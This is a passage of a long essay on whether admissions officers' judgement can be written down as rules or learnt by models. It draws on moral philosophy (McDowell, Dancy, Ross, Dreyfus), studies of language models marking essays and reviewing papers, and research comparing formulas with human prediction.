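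The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced the need for discretion to language. As Furlan explains, Hart thought rules are always to some extent "open-textured", so people must interpret them before applying them. Ben plainly cared for a sick relative. It is less clear whether driving a grandmother to dialysis once a week qualifies as care, or interpreting for a father at the hospital. The college could agree completely about what it values and still face this question. It could define care as at least fifteen hours a week, but officers would then argue about what counts as an hour of care, and the rule would exclude somebody who did fourteen. Hart thought people who hope for rules explicit enough to remove all discretion misunderstand how rules work.

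Even an officer who has all the facts and no trouble with words may be unable to choose between Ana, who has achieved more, and Ben, who has done more with less. Hooker describes a familiar kind of moral theory that has several basic principles but no strict order of priority among them. A strict order would make conflicts easy to resolve: never do A, never do B unless you must to avoid A, and so on.

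Some philosophers add that certain values cannot be measured on a common scale, so no amount of one exactly equals a given amount of another. One way to test for this is to improve one option slightly. If the officer thought Ana and Ben were exactly level, ten more points on Ana's SAT should put Ana ahead. If the officer still cannot say who has the stronger claim, she did not think they were level. She may be unsure, or she may be comparing values that have no common scale.

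A formula gives an answer even when the considerations have no common measure, because its weights set how much of one counts as equal to a given amount of another. If nothing makes Ana's claim stronger or weaker than Ben's, then a formula that picks Ana is not mistaken, and neither is an officer who picks Ben. McDowell himself allows that there may not always be one right answer about what to do. The lack of a common measure is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have discovered the correct weights, but it is not a reason to think that officers would choose better.

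### Principles that leave room for judgement

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, proposed principles that can hold even in awkward cases. They include duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, be just, help others and not harm them. Each duty always counts, but another can outweigh it. Hooker defends this kind of view with the example of someone who can only call an ambulance by stealing a stranger's change. The theft is right, but the fact that it is theft still counts against it.

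An admissions office could adopt principles like these: achievement and doing well in hard circumstances count in favour of an applicant, and gaps in preparation count against. The cases that the college's drafts failed to handle are not exceptions to these principles. Dev's missing calculus, for example, is a conflict between two of the principles.

Ross's approach is a good defence of principles, but it means giving up on codification. Hooker accepts that we need judgement when principles conflict, and at a selective college they conflict in nearly every file that is hard to decide. Wallace defends principles in a similar way, complaining that McDowell attacks a caricature, because sophisticated followers of Kant do not think anyone can apply moral principles mechanically. Even someone who accepts a principle of kindness needs perception and imagination to work out what would be kind in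 a particular case. Wallace seems right about this, and right that McDowell gives no general reason to think principles inadequate. But a college cannot use such principles to replace perceptive people, because it would need perceptive people to apply them.

Christine Swanton's proposal has the same limitation. *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics* accepts Dancy's view that a reason for an action in one case can be a reason against it in another, but still treats virtue ethics as codifiable through "virtue rules". One such rule would be "Be just to applicants who have had few opportunities". An officer could learn something from this rule, but to follow it she would already have to know what justice requires in Ben's case.

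The disagreement is partly about what counts as a rule. Chappell, in *Virtues and rules*, notes that rules range from the vague ("Don't be a jerk") to the specific ("Don't throw your drinks over people"), and argues that every reason is already a rule of some sort. If Ben's circumstances are a reason to overlook his bad year, they are also a reason to overlook the same bad year for anyone exactly like him in exactly the same situation. Applying reasons consistently in this way helps prevent favouritism, but the next applicant will not be exactly like Ben, so the college needs to know how broad a rule can be and still give the right answers.

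### Why have rules that sometimes go wrong?

Hooker has another argument for principles, which does not depend on their always being right. In his example, a farmer asks you to help with the harvest now in return for help with yours next month. Each of you will go bankrupt without the other's help. You can't enforce the deal, the farmer's reputation is not at stake, and you know only the farmer's moral outlook. The farmer might be Patty, a particularist who believes that any fact might turn out to deprive a promise of its force. Or it might be Gerry, who believes that a promise always counts, though he would break one to save a relative's life. Hooker thinks you would do better to deal with Gerry, which seems right.

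Hooker does not assume that Gerry judges more correctly than Patty. Someone who never broke a promise would be more predictable than Gerry but, in Hooker's view, would sometimes act wrongly.

Applicants are in a similar position, since a sixteen-year-old choosing between an easy course and a hard one needs to know whether colleges will reward the hard one two years later. Dancy replies that people who judge case by case can be predictable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the question is which approach is more predictable, and that principles with enough qualifications may lose their advantage. The interviews from South Korea give Hooker some support, because officers and professors there interpreted the same class rank in opposite ways.

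Rules adopted in advance may also stop people from unknowingly deciding in their own favour. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case, but that may be too much to expect of people with something at stake. The Korean professor who stopped criticising his colleagues' bias when his own son got a poor rank could have looked hard at the reasons and still seen his son's side most clearly.

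These are reasons for a college to have rules even if following them means misjudging some applicants. McDowell could accept all these reasons, because they do not show that the rules capture what a good judge would decide.

### Can a longer code do better?

When short rules fail, the obvious response is to write longer ones. The philosopher Henry Richardson describes a version of this, which he calls "specification", in which we take a general principle and add clauses about who, when, where and how. In medicine, "respect autonomy" might become "follow the advance directives of patients who were competent when they wrote them". The college did something similar when it amended its rule for carers.

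Furlan objects that this has no natural stopping place. He compares the result to the US tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages. He predicts a mass of detailed rules that nobody can teach and that conflict with one another, with each conflict calling for another rule. This objection is serious if admissions officers with 875 files each have to apply the rules, but much less so if a computer does, because it could check every page for every applicant. But people would still have to write the rules, and they might find it very hard to tell whether the rules were any good.

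Furlan also argues that, whoever applies the code, no finite set of principles could account for every combination of facts, because there are potentially infinitely many. This does not follow. "Add 2" covers infinitely many numbers, and "reject anyone with an average below 3.5" covers every file that anyone could submit. Furlan needs to show that the combinations that matter follow no finite set of patterns, which their number alone does not show.

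Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue for the opposite conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They think a person with practical wisdom can deal reliably with new situations, and that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons and a finite number of other facts can affect those reasons in regular ways. Some of their critics reply that wise people are less reliable than this, and may fail when a situation is completely new. What we know of admissions officers makes this reply plausible, but it also weakens the case for leaving hard cases to them.

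### Must there be a pattern?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how our verdicts respond to facts. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. When we later learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again. Each time, we change our minds because of information that we could state without moral words.

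They then consider how we learn to use a word like "right". We meet a limited number of examples, then apply the word to new cases. In a passage Furlan quotes, they say this ability shows we have grasped "the complex commonality" in the examples, even if we find it hard to state. If right acts had nothing in common, there would be nothing to learn. The same reasoning applies to admissions: if new officers learn what "outstanding in context" means by going through old files with a colleague, and then agree with that colleague about new files, both must be responding to something in the files.

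Defenders of the uncodifiability thesis have replied that the cases may have nothing in common that we could describe in purely factual terms. The other features of fair decisions might look like a jumble to someone who did not already understand fairness. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, finds no compelling argument against this "shapeless" view in the work of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Furlan suggests that there is a rough pattern, with exceptions that nobody can list. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, thinks that factual descriptions seem unable to capture moral terms because of quite general factors that are not specific to values. If so, "fair" may be hard to define for much the same reasons as "game".

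Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to be right that there is a pattern. If a person can learn it from a limited number of files, the right verdicts must depend on the facts in a fairly regular way. But the college can't write its code just from knowing that a pattern exists. Most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the grammar of their language, and good officers may be in the same position.

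### Does the argument apply only to machines?

The "add 2" example shows that no formula guarantees how anyone will go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments of this kind, if they work, seem to work wherever people apply concepts or reason at all. The example does not support reading McDowell as having shown that people have something machines lack because machines only follow rules. The pupil who writes 1004 is human, and a pocket calculator will get 1002 every time it adds 2 to 1000.

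McDowell imagines a case rather like the calculator's, in which a person continues with 1002 and 1004, as we would expect, but feels detached from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from reason. Something has gone wrong with him although all his numbers are right. McDowell also accepts that a physiological mechanism might explain scientifically why a person's behaviour stays on course, so his argument allows for a mechanism that gives all the right answers. But he would deny that having such a mechanism amounts to exercising judgement. That might matter a great deal to Ben, if he hopes that somebody will understand his year at home. It is relevant to whether a machine should decide, though not to whether the machine would choose the same applicants.

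McDowell's reliance on shared reactions is also a problem for human selectors. Wallace thinks the most promising way to develop McDowell's account is to compare the good judge to a wine connoisseur, who can say what is good about each bottle without a general test for good wine. Wallace argues that we trust connoisseurs only when they largely agree. But admissions officers disagree about whether to judge the whole file or the whole context, and the Korean selectors disagreed about which applicants deserved a correction. Wallace also worries that only people with the right training can appreciate a connoisseur's reasons. If so, a rejected applicant might need an admissions officer's training to understand why she was turned down.

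### Short lists, finite lists and computation

People who say good judgement cannot be written down as rules may mean that no short list is enough, that no finite list is enough, or that no computation could match a good judge's verdicts.

The claim about short lists is well supported. The college had to keep amending a rule about a single feature of a file, and Dancy and Hart help to explain why the amendments would have to continue. Ross and Hooker, who believe in principles, also leave conflicts between principles to judgement.

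The claim about finite lists depends on what counts as a list. Richard Holton, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, describes a view on which some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. Applications, however, have a limited length. Suppose that a file can hold 10,000 characters and that there are thirty characters to choose from. The number of possible files then has more than 14,000 digits, but it is finite. If a good judge would give a single verdict on each file, there is a finite table that pairs every file with the right verdict. (If the verdict also depends on the other applicants, the table has to cover combinations of files, which makes it far longer but still finite.)

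Nobody could ever write this table, and it would not explain any of the verdicts. For similar reasons, philosophers on both sides agree that such exhaustive generalisations are not moral principles. This leaves the claim that no finite list of principles could both explain the verdicts and cover every case. McDowell and Dancy make this claim plausible, but McKeever and Ridge give some reason to doubt it, and the question is still open.

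None of these arguments supports the claim about computation. The table is impossible to build, but it shows that a computation could logically match a good judge on every file. A usable program would have to use whatever pattern there is in the cases instead of listing them. McDowell argues that no set of principles would let a person deduce the verdicts, but a program need not contain such principles. Its instructions might describe how to adjust numbers in response to examples, without mentioning grades or sick parents. Someone who says that a computer cannot judge Ben's file because good judgement cannot be written down as rules would still have to show that a program could not learn from examples what officers learn from them.

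## Can a system learn from examples what no rule states?

### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face among thousands, but we usually can't say how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. An experienced admissions officer may have some too. She might correctly sense that an applicant did not write his own essay, but be unable to say which sentence made her think so.

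The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based an argument about computers on observations like this. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked researchers who hoped to produce intelligence by giving programs facts and rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. With practice she starts to listen to the engine, and eventually she changes gear without thinking. The brothers concluded that people rely on rules mostly in the early stages. An expert who has to state her rules will fall back on the ones she learnt as a beginner, so a college that interviewed its best admissions officer would get a beginner's rules.

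The conclusion that no machine can do it also depends on the premise that a computer can do only what somebody has stated as rules. Training a model on examples shows that this premise is false. The engineers who build a face-recognition system know no more than Polanyi did about how we tell faces apart. They only write instructions for adjusting the system's internal numbers until its answers match the names on a large set of photographs.

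Dreyfus revised his argument in a new edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, do not need rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may continue from them in a way that no person would, like the pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. Dreyfus thought a network might have to share our needs, emotions and kind of body to recognise the same similarities we do.

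He illustrated the danger with a story about army researchers who trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did well on photographs they had held back for testing but failed on a new batch. They had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network had learnt to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but a model that reads applications could easily make the same mistake.

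### From an essay to a score

Suppose a college wants a model to recognise perseverance in short essays. The program cuts each essay into words and parts of words, and replaces each piece with a list of numbers. It then recalculates these lists many times, letting the pieces affect one another, so that "dropped" ends up with different numbers in "my grades dropped" and "I dropped my brother at school". Finally it reduces everything to a single number, z, and converts that into a probability:

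p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

If z is 0 the probability is 0.5, and if z is 2 it is about 0.88.

At first these probabilities are useless, so the college asks people to read several thousand essays and label each one 1 if it shows perseverance and 0 if not. Say the readers give Ben's essay a 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.40. A common measure of the error is −ln(p), which here is −ln(0.40) = 0.92. For each of the model's millions of internal numbers, the training procedure calculates whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the error, then moves it a little in the direction that decreases the error. Ben's essay might now get 0.45, with an error of 0.80. After many passes through the essays, the developers check the model on essays it did not train on.

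Nobody has to define perseverance, though the readers do have to recognise it. A few thousand essays can be enough because the model has usually already trained on a great deal of other text.

A college can give a current language model an instruction, such as "mark this out of 100", instead of labelled essays. The model has also learnt from examples, but its developers collected them, and they may have little to do with how the college judges essays.

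In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira et al., 2023), research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 essays and labelled each for seven qualities, including leadership and "prosocial purpose", or a willingness to help others. Each essay described an activity or a job in only about 150 words. According to CU Boulder's *Should AI read your college essay?*, a model gave "I donated clothing to a homeless shelter" a 99.8% probability of showing prosocial purpose, and "I like cheese" less than 1%.

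The models largely reproduced the human readers' labels across demographic groups. Women scored slightly higher than men on prosocial purpose, as in earlier research. The team then ran the models on 309,594 applications from 2008 and 2009 and checked who had graduated within six years. The models' scores helped predict graduation even after the researchers controlled for test scores, demographics and other factors, although the relationship was small.

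This is good evidence that a model can learn a modest piece of tacit judgement, but much weaker evidence about selection. The models were asked to recognise whether an essay expresses a wish to help others, which is a different task from deciding whether Ben should get a place ahead of Ana. They also had no way to check whether anyone had donated any clothes. Unlike applicants in 2008, an applicant today could have a chatbot's help and a reason to write for a machine. The researchers did not want their tools to replace admissions officers, and no college was using the tools when the study appeared.

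### Marking undergraduate work

Marking a whole undergraduate assignment takes more judgement than marking a 150-word essay. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) gave three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. University staff had already marked them all for students' degrees. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model, and tested it on the other 608.

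The table shows how closely the models' rankings of the assignments matched the human ranking (1 would be a perfect match), and how often a model and a human put an assignment in the same class, out of five from a first to a fail. Each range covers the three models.

| University | Assignments tested | Rank correlation | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.58 to 0.67 | 55% to 62% |
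| Nottingham | 138 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 48% to 57% |
| Manchester Met | 364 | 0.34 to 0.43 | 34% to 37% |

Human markers also disagree with each other. In earlier research on a psychology degree, correlations between first and second markers on compulsory courses ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. At Cambridge, the models matched the human marks about as closely as some human markers match each other, but at the other two universities their correlations were near the bottom of that range or below it, and no model was best at all three.

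All three models squeezed their marks towards the middle. When people had marked two assignments ten points apart, the models marked them about three points apart. On average, the models marked first-class work about 12 points too low and work with marks below 50 about 12 points too high. This would be a serious problem for awarding degrees, but it matters less for selection, because a model that squeezed every mark but kept the order would choose the same applicants. The low rank correlations are a bigger problem for a selective college.

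Some of the disagreement may also come from the human markers. A mark as high as 80 is probably due partly to luck, so a second marker would on average give the same essay a bit less. Corsi and colleagues had only one agreed mark for each assignment, so they could not separate the models' errors from the markers' errors.

Universities often use a second marker to catch the first one's mistakes, but a second model may not catch the mistakes of the first. The three models all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, where they also agreed least with human markers. Corsi and colleagues conclude that when models share a bias, their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

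The models' marks also seem to have depended more on the surface of the writing than human marks did. Measurable features such as vocabulary and length, together with the university, accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks but between 32% and 37% in each model's marks. Sentence complexity helped to predict the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks. A model could therefore favour Ana's polished essay over Ben's for reasons that a human marker would ignore.

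Giving the models each university's full marking criteria made no difference to two of them and made Gemini considerably worse. This seems to fit Dreyfus's view, since it suggests that most of what the markers knew was not in the criteria. But the models received no marked assignments to learn from, and Corsi and colleagues accept that a system with examples might do better. The study therefore tests whether a general model already shares these markers' judgement, and leaves open whether it could learn that judgement from examples.

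Models have done better in other research. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), by Fox, Samra and Jung, used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the exams that British pupils take at sixteen. Two examiners had marked each answer, and the best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. All three researchers work for Medly AI, and they present the result as a case for cheap automated marking. The result can still be reconciled with the university results. GCSE examiners work from mark schemes that specify what earns each mark, so the people who wrote the schemes have already done much of the judging, whereas a psychology lecturer has to decide how good an argument is.

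The models' errors also don't always go in the same direction. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a journal article that found AI tools too generous on average, whereas the models that Corsi and colleagues tested were slightly too harsh. A university therefore couldn't fix the problem by using a correction worked out elsewhere.

### Reviewing research papers

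Journals and research funders also select, and they rely on peer reviewers, specialists who read and criticise a piece of work. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the same papers. They used rapidPeer, a service founded at Harvard that pays academics to comment on colleagues' drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human reviews as high or very high quality.

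The corpus contained 134 human reviews of 124 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with web access and instructions written for an AI. A different model, GPT-5.5, then compared the reviews. Because a model might favor AI prose for its style, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked three former journal editors to judge ten randomly chosen pairs.

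Jones (2026) reports in *AI Article Review 'Better Than Humans at Their Best'* that the AI judge preferred the AI review in every pair, and that the editors preferred it in 87% of their comparisons, or 26 of 30 if each editor judged all ten pairs. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. King told Jones that he had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

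The sociologist Hendrik Erz thinks the comparison has serious flaws (*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, 2026). He objects that a language model judged the reviews on criteria that a language model had produced, and he cites signs that the human judges were not specialists in the papers' subjects. Someone outside a field may not notice that a confident criticism is irrelevant. But Erz has used language models to review his own drafts for years and believes they are excellent at it.

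In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. Criticisms from a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 met all three tests 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average, so some of the advantage may come from leaving out minor points.

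Kim and colleagues also identified 16 weaknesses that the AI reviewers had and the humans did not. One was a poor grasp of what counts as acceptable method in a particular subfield, the sort of thing researchers learn from colleagues and rarely write down. Two AI reviewers raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans.

These studies make it hard to argue that a machine cannot judge academic work at all, but they show less about selection. The rapidPeer guidelines tell reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal, so King and Worthington compared reviewers' ability to find problems and suggest improvements. An editor with a hundred papers and room for ten has to decide which problems are fatal and which papers are worth publishing despite their flaws. Humans are not very consistent at this. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments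 at a large AI conference in which one committee rejected about half the papers that another accepted.

Models also seem to be weaker at open-ended work than at finding faults in a document they are given. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested newer versions of both along with four other models, and none of the six reached the required standard. The models had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

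That preference would be a problem in admissions, since some applicants will have written their essays with the same model that reads them. But Epoch's standard is demanding, and an officer with twenty minutes for each file might not meet an equivalent one either.

### Cases without precedent

Only the part of Dreyfus's objection about generalising remains. Suppose Eva applies to the college after finishing school in a refugee camp, where she followed lessons on the radio, and she has no transcript. The college has never had an applicant like her, so a model trained on its past decisions has no similar case to learn from. The model will still produce a score, perhaps by treating her missing grades as average.

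A language model is in a better position, because it has been trained on text about refugee camps and schooling in wartime, and may draw on more information about both than the officer has. An applicant who is unusual for this college may still resemble cases in that text. The officer, however, can realise that the form was not designed for someone like Eva, and phone the charity that ran the lessons.

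Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, call this ability "not-knowing" and count it as part of practical wisdom. Their example is an emergency nurse who stays alert to the possibility that a seemingly routine case is serious. They argue that automated systems cannot do this because such systems need known data and preset goals. That reasonably described many scoring systems, but a language model can easily write "this file does not contain enough information; ask for a reference".

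Choosing the right files to refer to a person is harder. Sidney D'Mello, one of Lira's co-authors, wants AI tools to indicate when they are less confident. Corsi and colleagues asked their three models to state their confidence in each mark, but left the answers out of the analysis because they were so uninformative. On this evidence, a college could not rely on a model to flag that Eva's file needs a person.

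### Learning the record instead of the standard

A model trained on a committee's decisions learns what the committee did, which reflects its habits and some chance as well as its standard. Chance tends to cancel out over thousands of files, so the model may be more consistent than the people it learnt from, but the habits remain. If the Korean professors who favoured pupils from exam schools had supplied the examples, a model would have learnt to favour those pupils too, and the more closely it matched the professors' decisions, the more it would have done so. Testing it on more of their decisions would not reveal the problem, because those decisions would show the same favouritism.

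New officers also learn from old files, and they pick up bad habits along with good ones. But they also hear the college's reasons, and can come to think that some of the files contradict those reasons. A trained scoring model receives only the files and the outcomes. A language model can, in principle, take an explanation into account. For example, the college could tell it to disregard the type of school. But instructions do not always work. When Corsi and colleagues told their models to stop bunching marks in the middle, none became more accurate and one became less accurate. Training on a different outcome might help, but the college would first have to decide what it is trying to achieve.

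Models can also reach the right verdict from the wrong evidence, as the tank detector did. If good applicants have tended to write complicated sentences, a model could match the officers' verdicts on thousands of files by measuring sentence complexity. If applicants found out, or software helped everybody write that way, its verdicts would go wrong all at once, although the model had not changed.

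A college can check for this by rewriting Ben's essay in plainer or fancier prose, without changing the content, and seeing whether the score moves. It could also move the illness to a different year from the dip in his grades, which should change the score. These checks are better evidence than the model's own explanation, which can be sensible but have little to do with how it arrived at the score. Officers can give such explanations too, but they are harder to test because they will remember having seen the essay before.

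Because of these three problems, a high rate of agreement on ordinary files, which most studies measure, is not enough to show that a system has learned what a good officer knows. All three are matters of degree that developers may reduce, and none proves that a system could never learn it.

### Is it enough to match a wise person's verdicts?

Even if developers solved these problems and a system gave the same verdict as the wisest officer on every file, including Eva's, philosophers would still disagree about whether it had practical wisdom.

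Aristotle would probably say no. In Nicomachean Ethics II.4, he says that someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance or because another person told them what to write, but a grammarian does it through their own knowledge of grammar. He sets further conditions for virtue. A just person must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character. The imaginary system does not match the officer by chance, and its behaviour is at least as settled as hers, but it is doubtful whether it chooses anything for its own sake.

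Koutsikouri and colleagues also argue that good judgement combines seven sources, including emotion, sensory perception, lived experience, theoretical knowledge and craft, and that most of these cannot be transferred to AI. Emotion, for instance, is valuable because it alerts us that something in a situation demands attention. If a system noticed the same things without emotion, as our imaginary one does, this argument would give us no reason to think its verdicts worse. To show that the system still lacks something, one has to argue that caring about applicants is part of wisdom itself, whatever it helps us to see.

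People who think of wisdom as a collection of abilities can more readily call a system wise. Karlan and Allen, who take that view of human wisdom, emphasise awareness of one's own limits. A system that reliably recognised which files it could not judge well would have that ability, and it would be strange to call an overconfident officer wise but not the system. On this view, a system could be wise in some respects and not in others, as most people are.

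I think the best argument on Aristotle's side concerns ends. In his terms, a system that can learn to match anyone's verdicts is clever, because it hits whatever target its developers set. If Harvard's officials had had such a system in the 1920s, they could have trained it on their own decisions, and it would have efficiently kept out Jewish applicants, which a wise officer would have refused to do.

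Language models complicate this, because their developers train them to refuse some requests. Training alone can't disqualify a disposition, since Aristotle thought that people become just by practising just acts under good laws and good teachers (II.1). A sceptic who dismisses these refusals as trained behaviour has to point to some other difference, such as that nothing matters to the model or that it has nothing to lose. Dreyfus's remark about needs and emotions would then be about caring rather than skill, and no test of marking or reviewing would bear on it directly.

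Responsibility is easier to separate from wisdom. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can help improve papers but thinks deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor. One can agree without thinking that the editor judges better, since even a foolish editor is fully responsible for a decision, however wise the adviser. Similarly, the universities that use a computer to rank Irish applicants are answerable for the result, and nobody thinks the computer is.

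Caring about the ends does matter in practice when the right verdict changes. Suppose the college has always treated a year of caring for a parent as something to excuse. An officer reads Ben's file, thinks about what that year required of him, and concludes that it should count in his favour. If she persuades her colleagues, the standard will change, and a model trained on the old decisions will be out of date. A language model might propose the same change, since people have made the argument in print. The college would then have to judge whether the argument was good, and it could not do so from its past decisions.

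## Do formulas predict applicants' success better than people do?

A college can find out whether Ben earned good grades and finished his degree, but nothing that happens to him later can show whether his year as a carer ought to count in his favour. Since the 1920s, researchers have used outcomes like grades and graduation to compare predictions made by a person, who looks at the information and forms an overall judgement, with predictions made by a formula, which combines the information in the same way for everyone. They usually report each method's validity, which is the correlation between its predictions and what later happened. A validity of 0 means the predictions were no use, and 1 means they were perfect.

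### From parole to college grades

In the earliest comparison, in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. For each person, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the number of previous offences, pointed towards success or failure. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided.

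In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year students' grades with those of a formula. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with more test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and they interviewed every student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

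Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, reviewed about twenty comparisons of formulas with expert judgment in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). After a later correction to one study, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every comparison. In an address to fellow psychologists, he credited clinicians with some abilities that hardly anything else could duplicate, because a therapist is "an organism like his client". But he did not expect those abilities to show in straightforward prediction.

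By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing formulas with people, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Formulas predicted clearly better in 64 studies, people did in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The eight studies that favored people had nothing obvious in common, and the experience of the people making the predictions made little difference. In the full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

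Nearly half of the studies were therefore ties. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper, but that is an argument about cost. On accuracy alone, people often matched the formula but rarely beat it, even though they usually had more information than it used.

### An admissions committee at Oregon

The psychologist Robyn Dawes applied this research to admissions in a 1971 study of his own department at the University of Oregon, which he describes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). In 1969, the department's professors rated the graduate students it had admitted between 1964 and 1967, from 5 for outstanding to 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty. Dawes used a formula to predict these ratings from each applicant's undergraduate grade average, the selectivity of their undergraduate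 college, and their score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test. The formula's predictions correlated with the professors' ratings at .38, compared with .19 for the admissions committee's own ratings.

The committee's figure is uncertain because it is based on only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes could not use the rest because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. The committee's true validity could plausibly be anywhere from about −.2 to nearly .6.

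Dawes had chosen the weights in this formula to fit the data as well as possible. He then tried weighting the three facts equally. Because grades and test scores are on different scales, this requires first converting each number into standard deviations (a measure of spread) above or below the average applicant. Suppose a college's applicants average 3.7 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1400 on the SAT, with a standard deviation of 100. Ana, with 3.9 and 1450, is 1.0 above average on grades and 0.5 above on the test, for a total of 1.5. Ben, with 3.6 and 1380, is 0.5 below and 0.2 below, for a total of −0.7.

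At Oregon, equal weights raised the validity to .48. Dawes reports a similar pattern in a study from the University of Illinois, where graduate students used ten facts about each of 90 other graduate students to predict their first-year grades. Students at Oregon later made predictions for the same 90 people. The table includes a "model of the judge", a formula fitted to a person's own predictions and then used in that person's place.

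| Who predicted what | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois students, grades | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon students, the same grades | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon committee, professors' ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Even formulas with random weights predicted better than the judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. None of the judges did better than a formula with equal weights, but they were students rather than experienced selectors.

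Weights matter so little because totals that weight the same facts differently tend to agree. If two measures are unrelated, a total that counts the first one double still correlates at .80 with a total that counts the second one double. If the measures correlate at .5, as two measures of academic ability might, the totals correlate at .93. Choosing the best weights also takes a lot of data. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 people for each fact in the formula, and the Illinois study had only nine per fact. A college can therefore use a formula without settling exactly how much a grade is worth, though it still has to decide which facts to include.

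### How large is the difference?

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combines the results of the 17 studies closest to our question. In these studies, which included 25 separate samples, people and a formula both predicted how workers or students would do. With one partial exception, the people had at least as much information as the formula. The table shows the average validities.

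| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Job training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The formula has two columns because of shrinkage. Weights fitted to one group partly reflect chance features of that group, so they predict less accurately for the next. The stricter estimate assumes that an organisation takes its weights from one sample and never improves them. The other assumes the best weights for the whole population. An organisation that kept refining its formula would get results between the two. On the stricter estimate, the formula's advantage disappears for advancement and for the other academic outcomes, but people do not predict better than the formula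 on any of the five.

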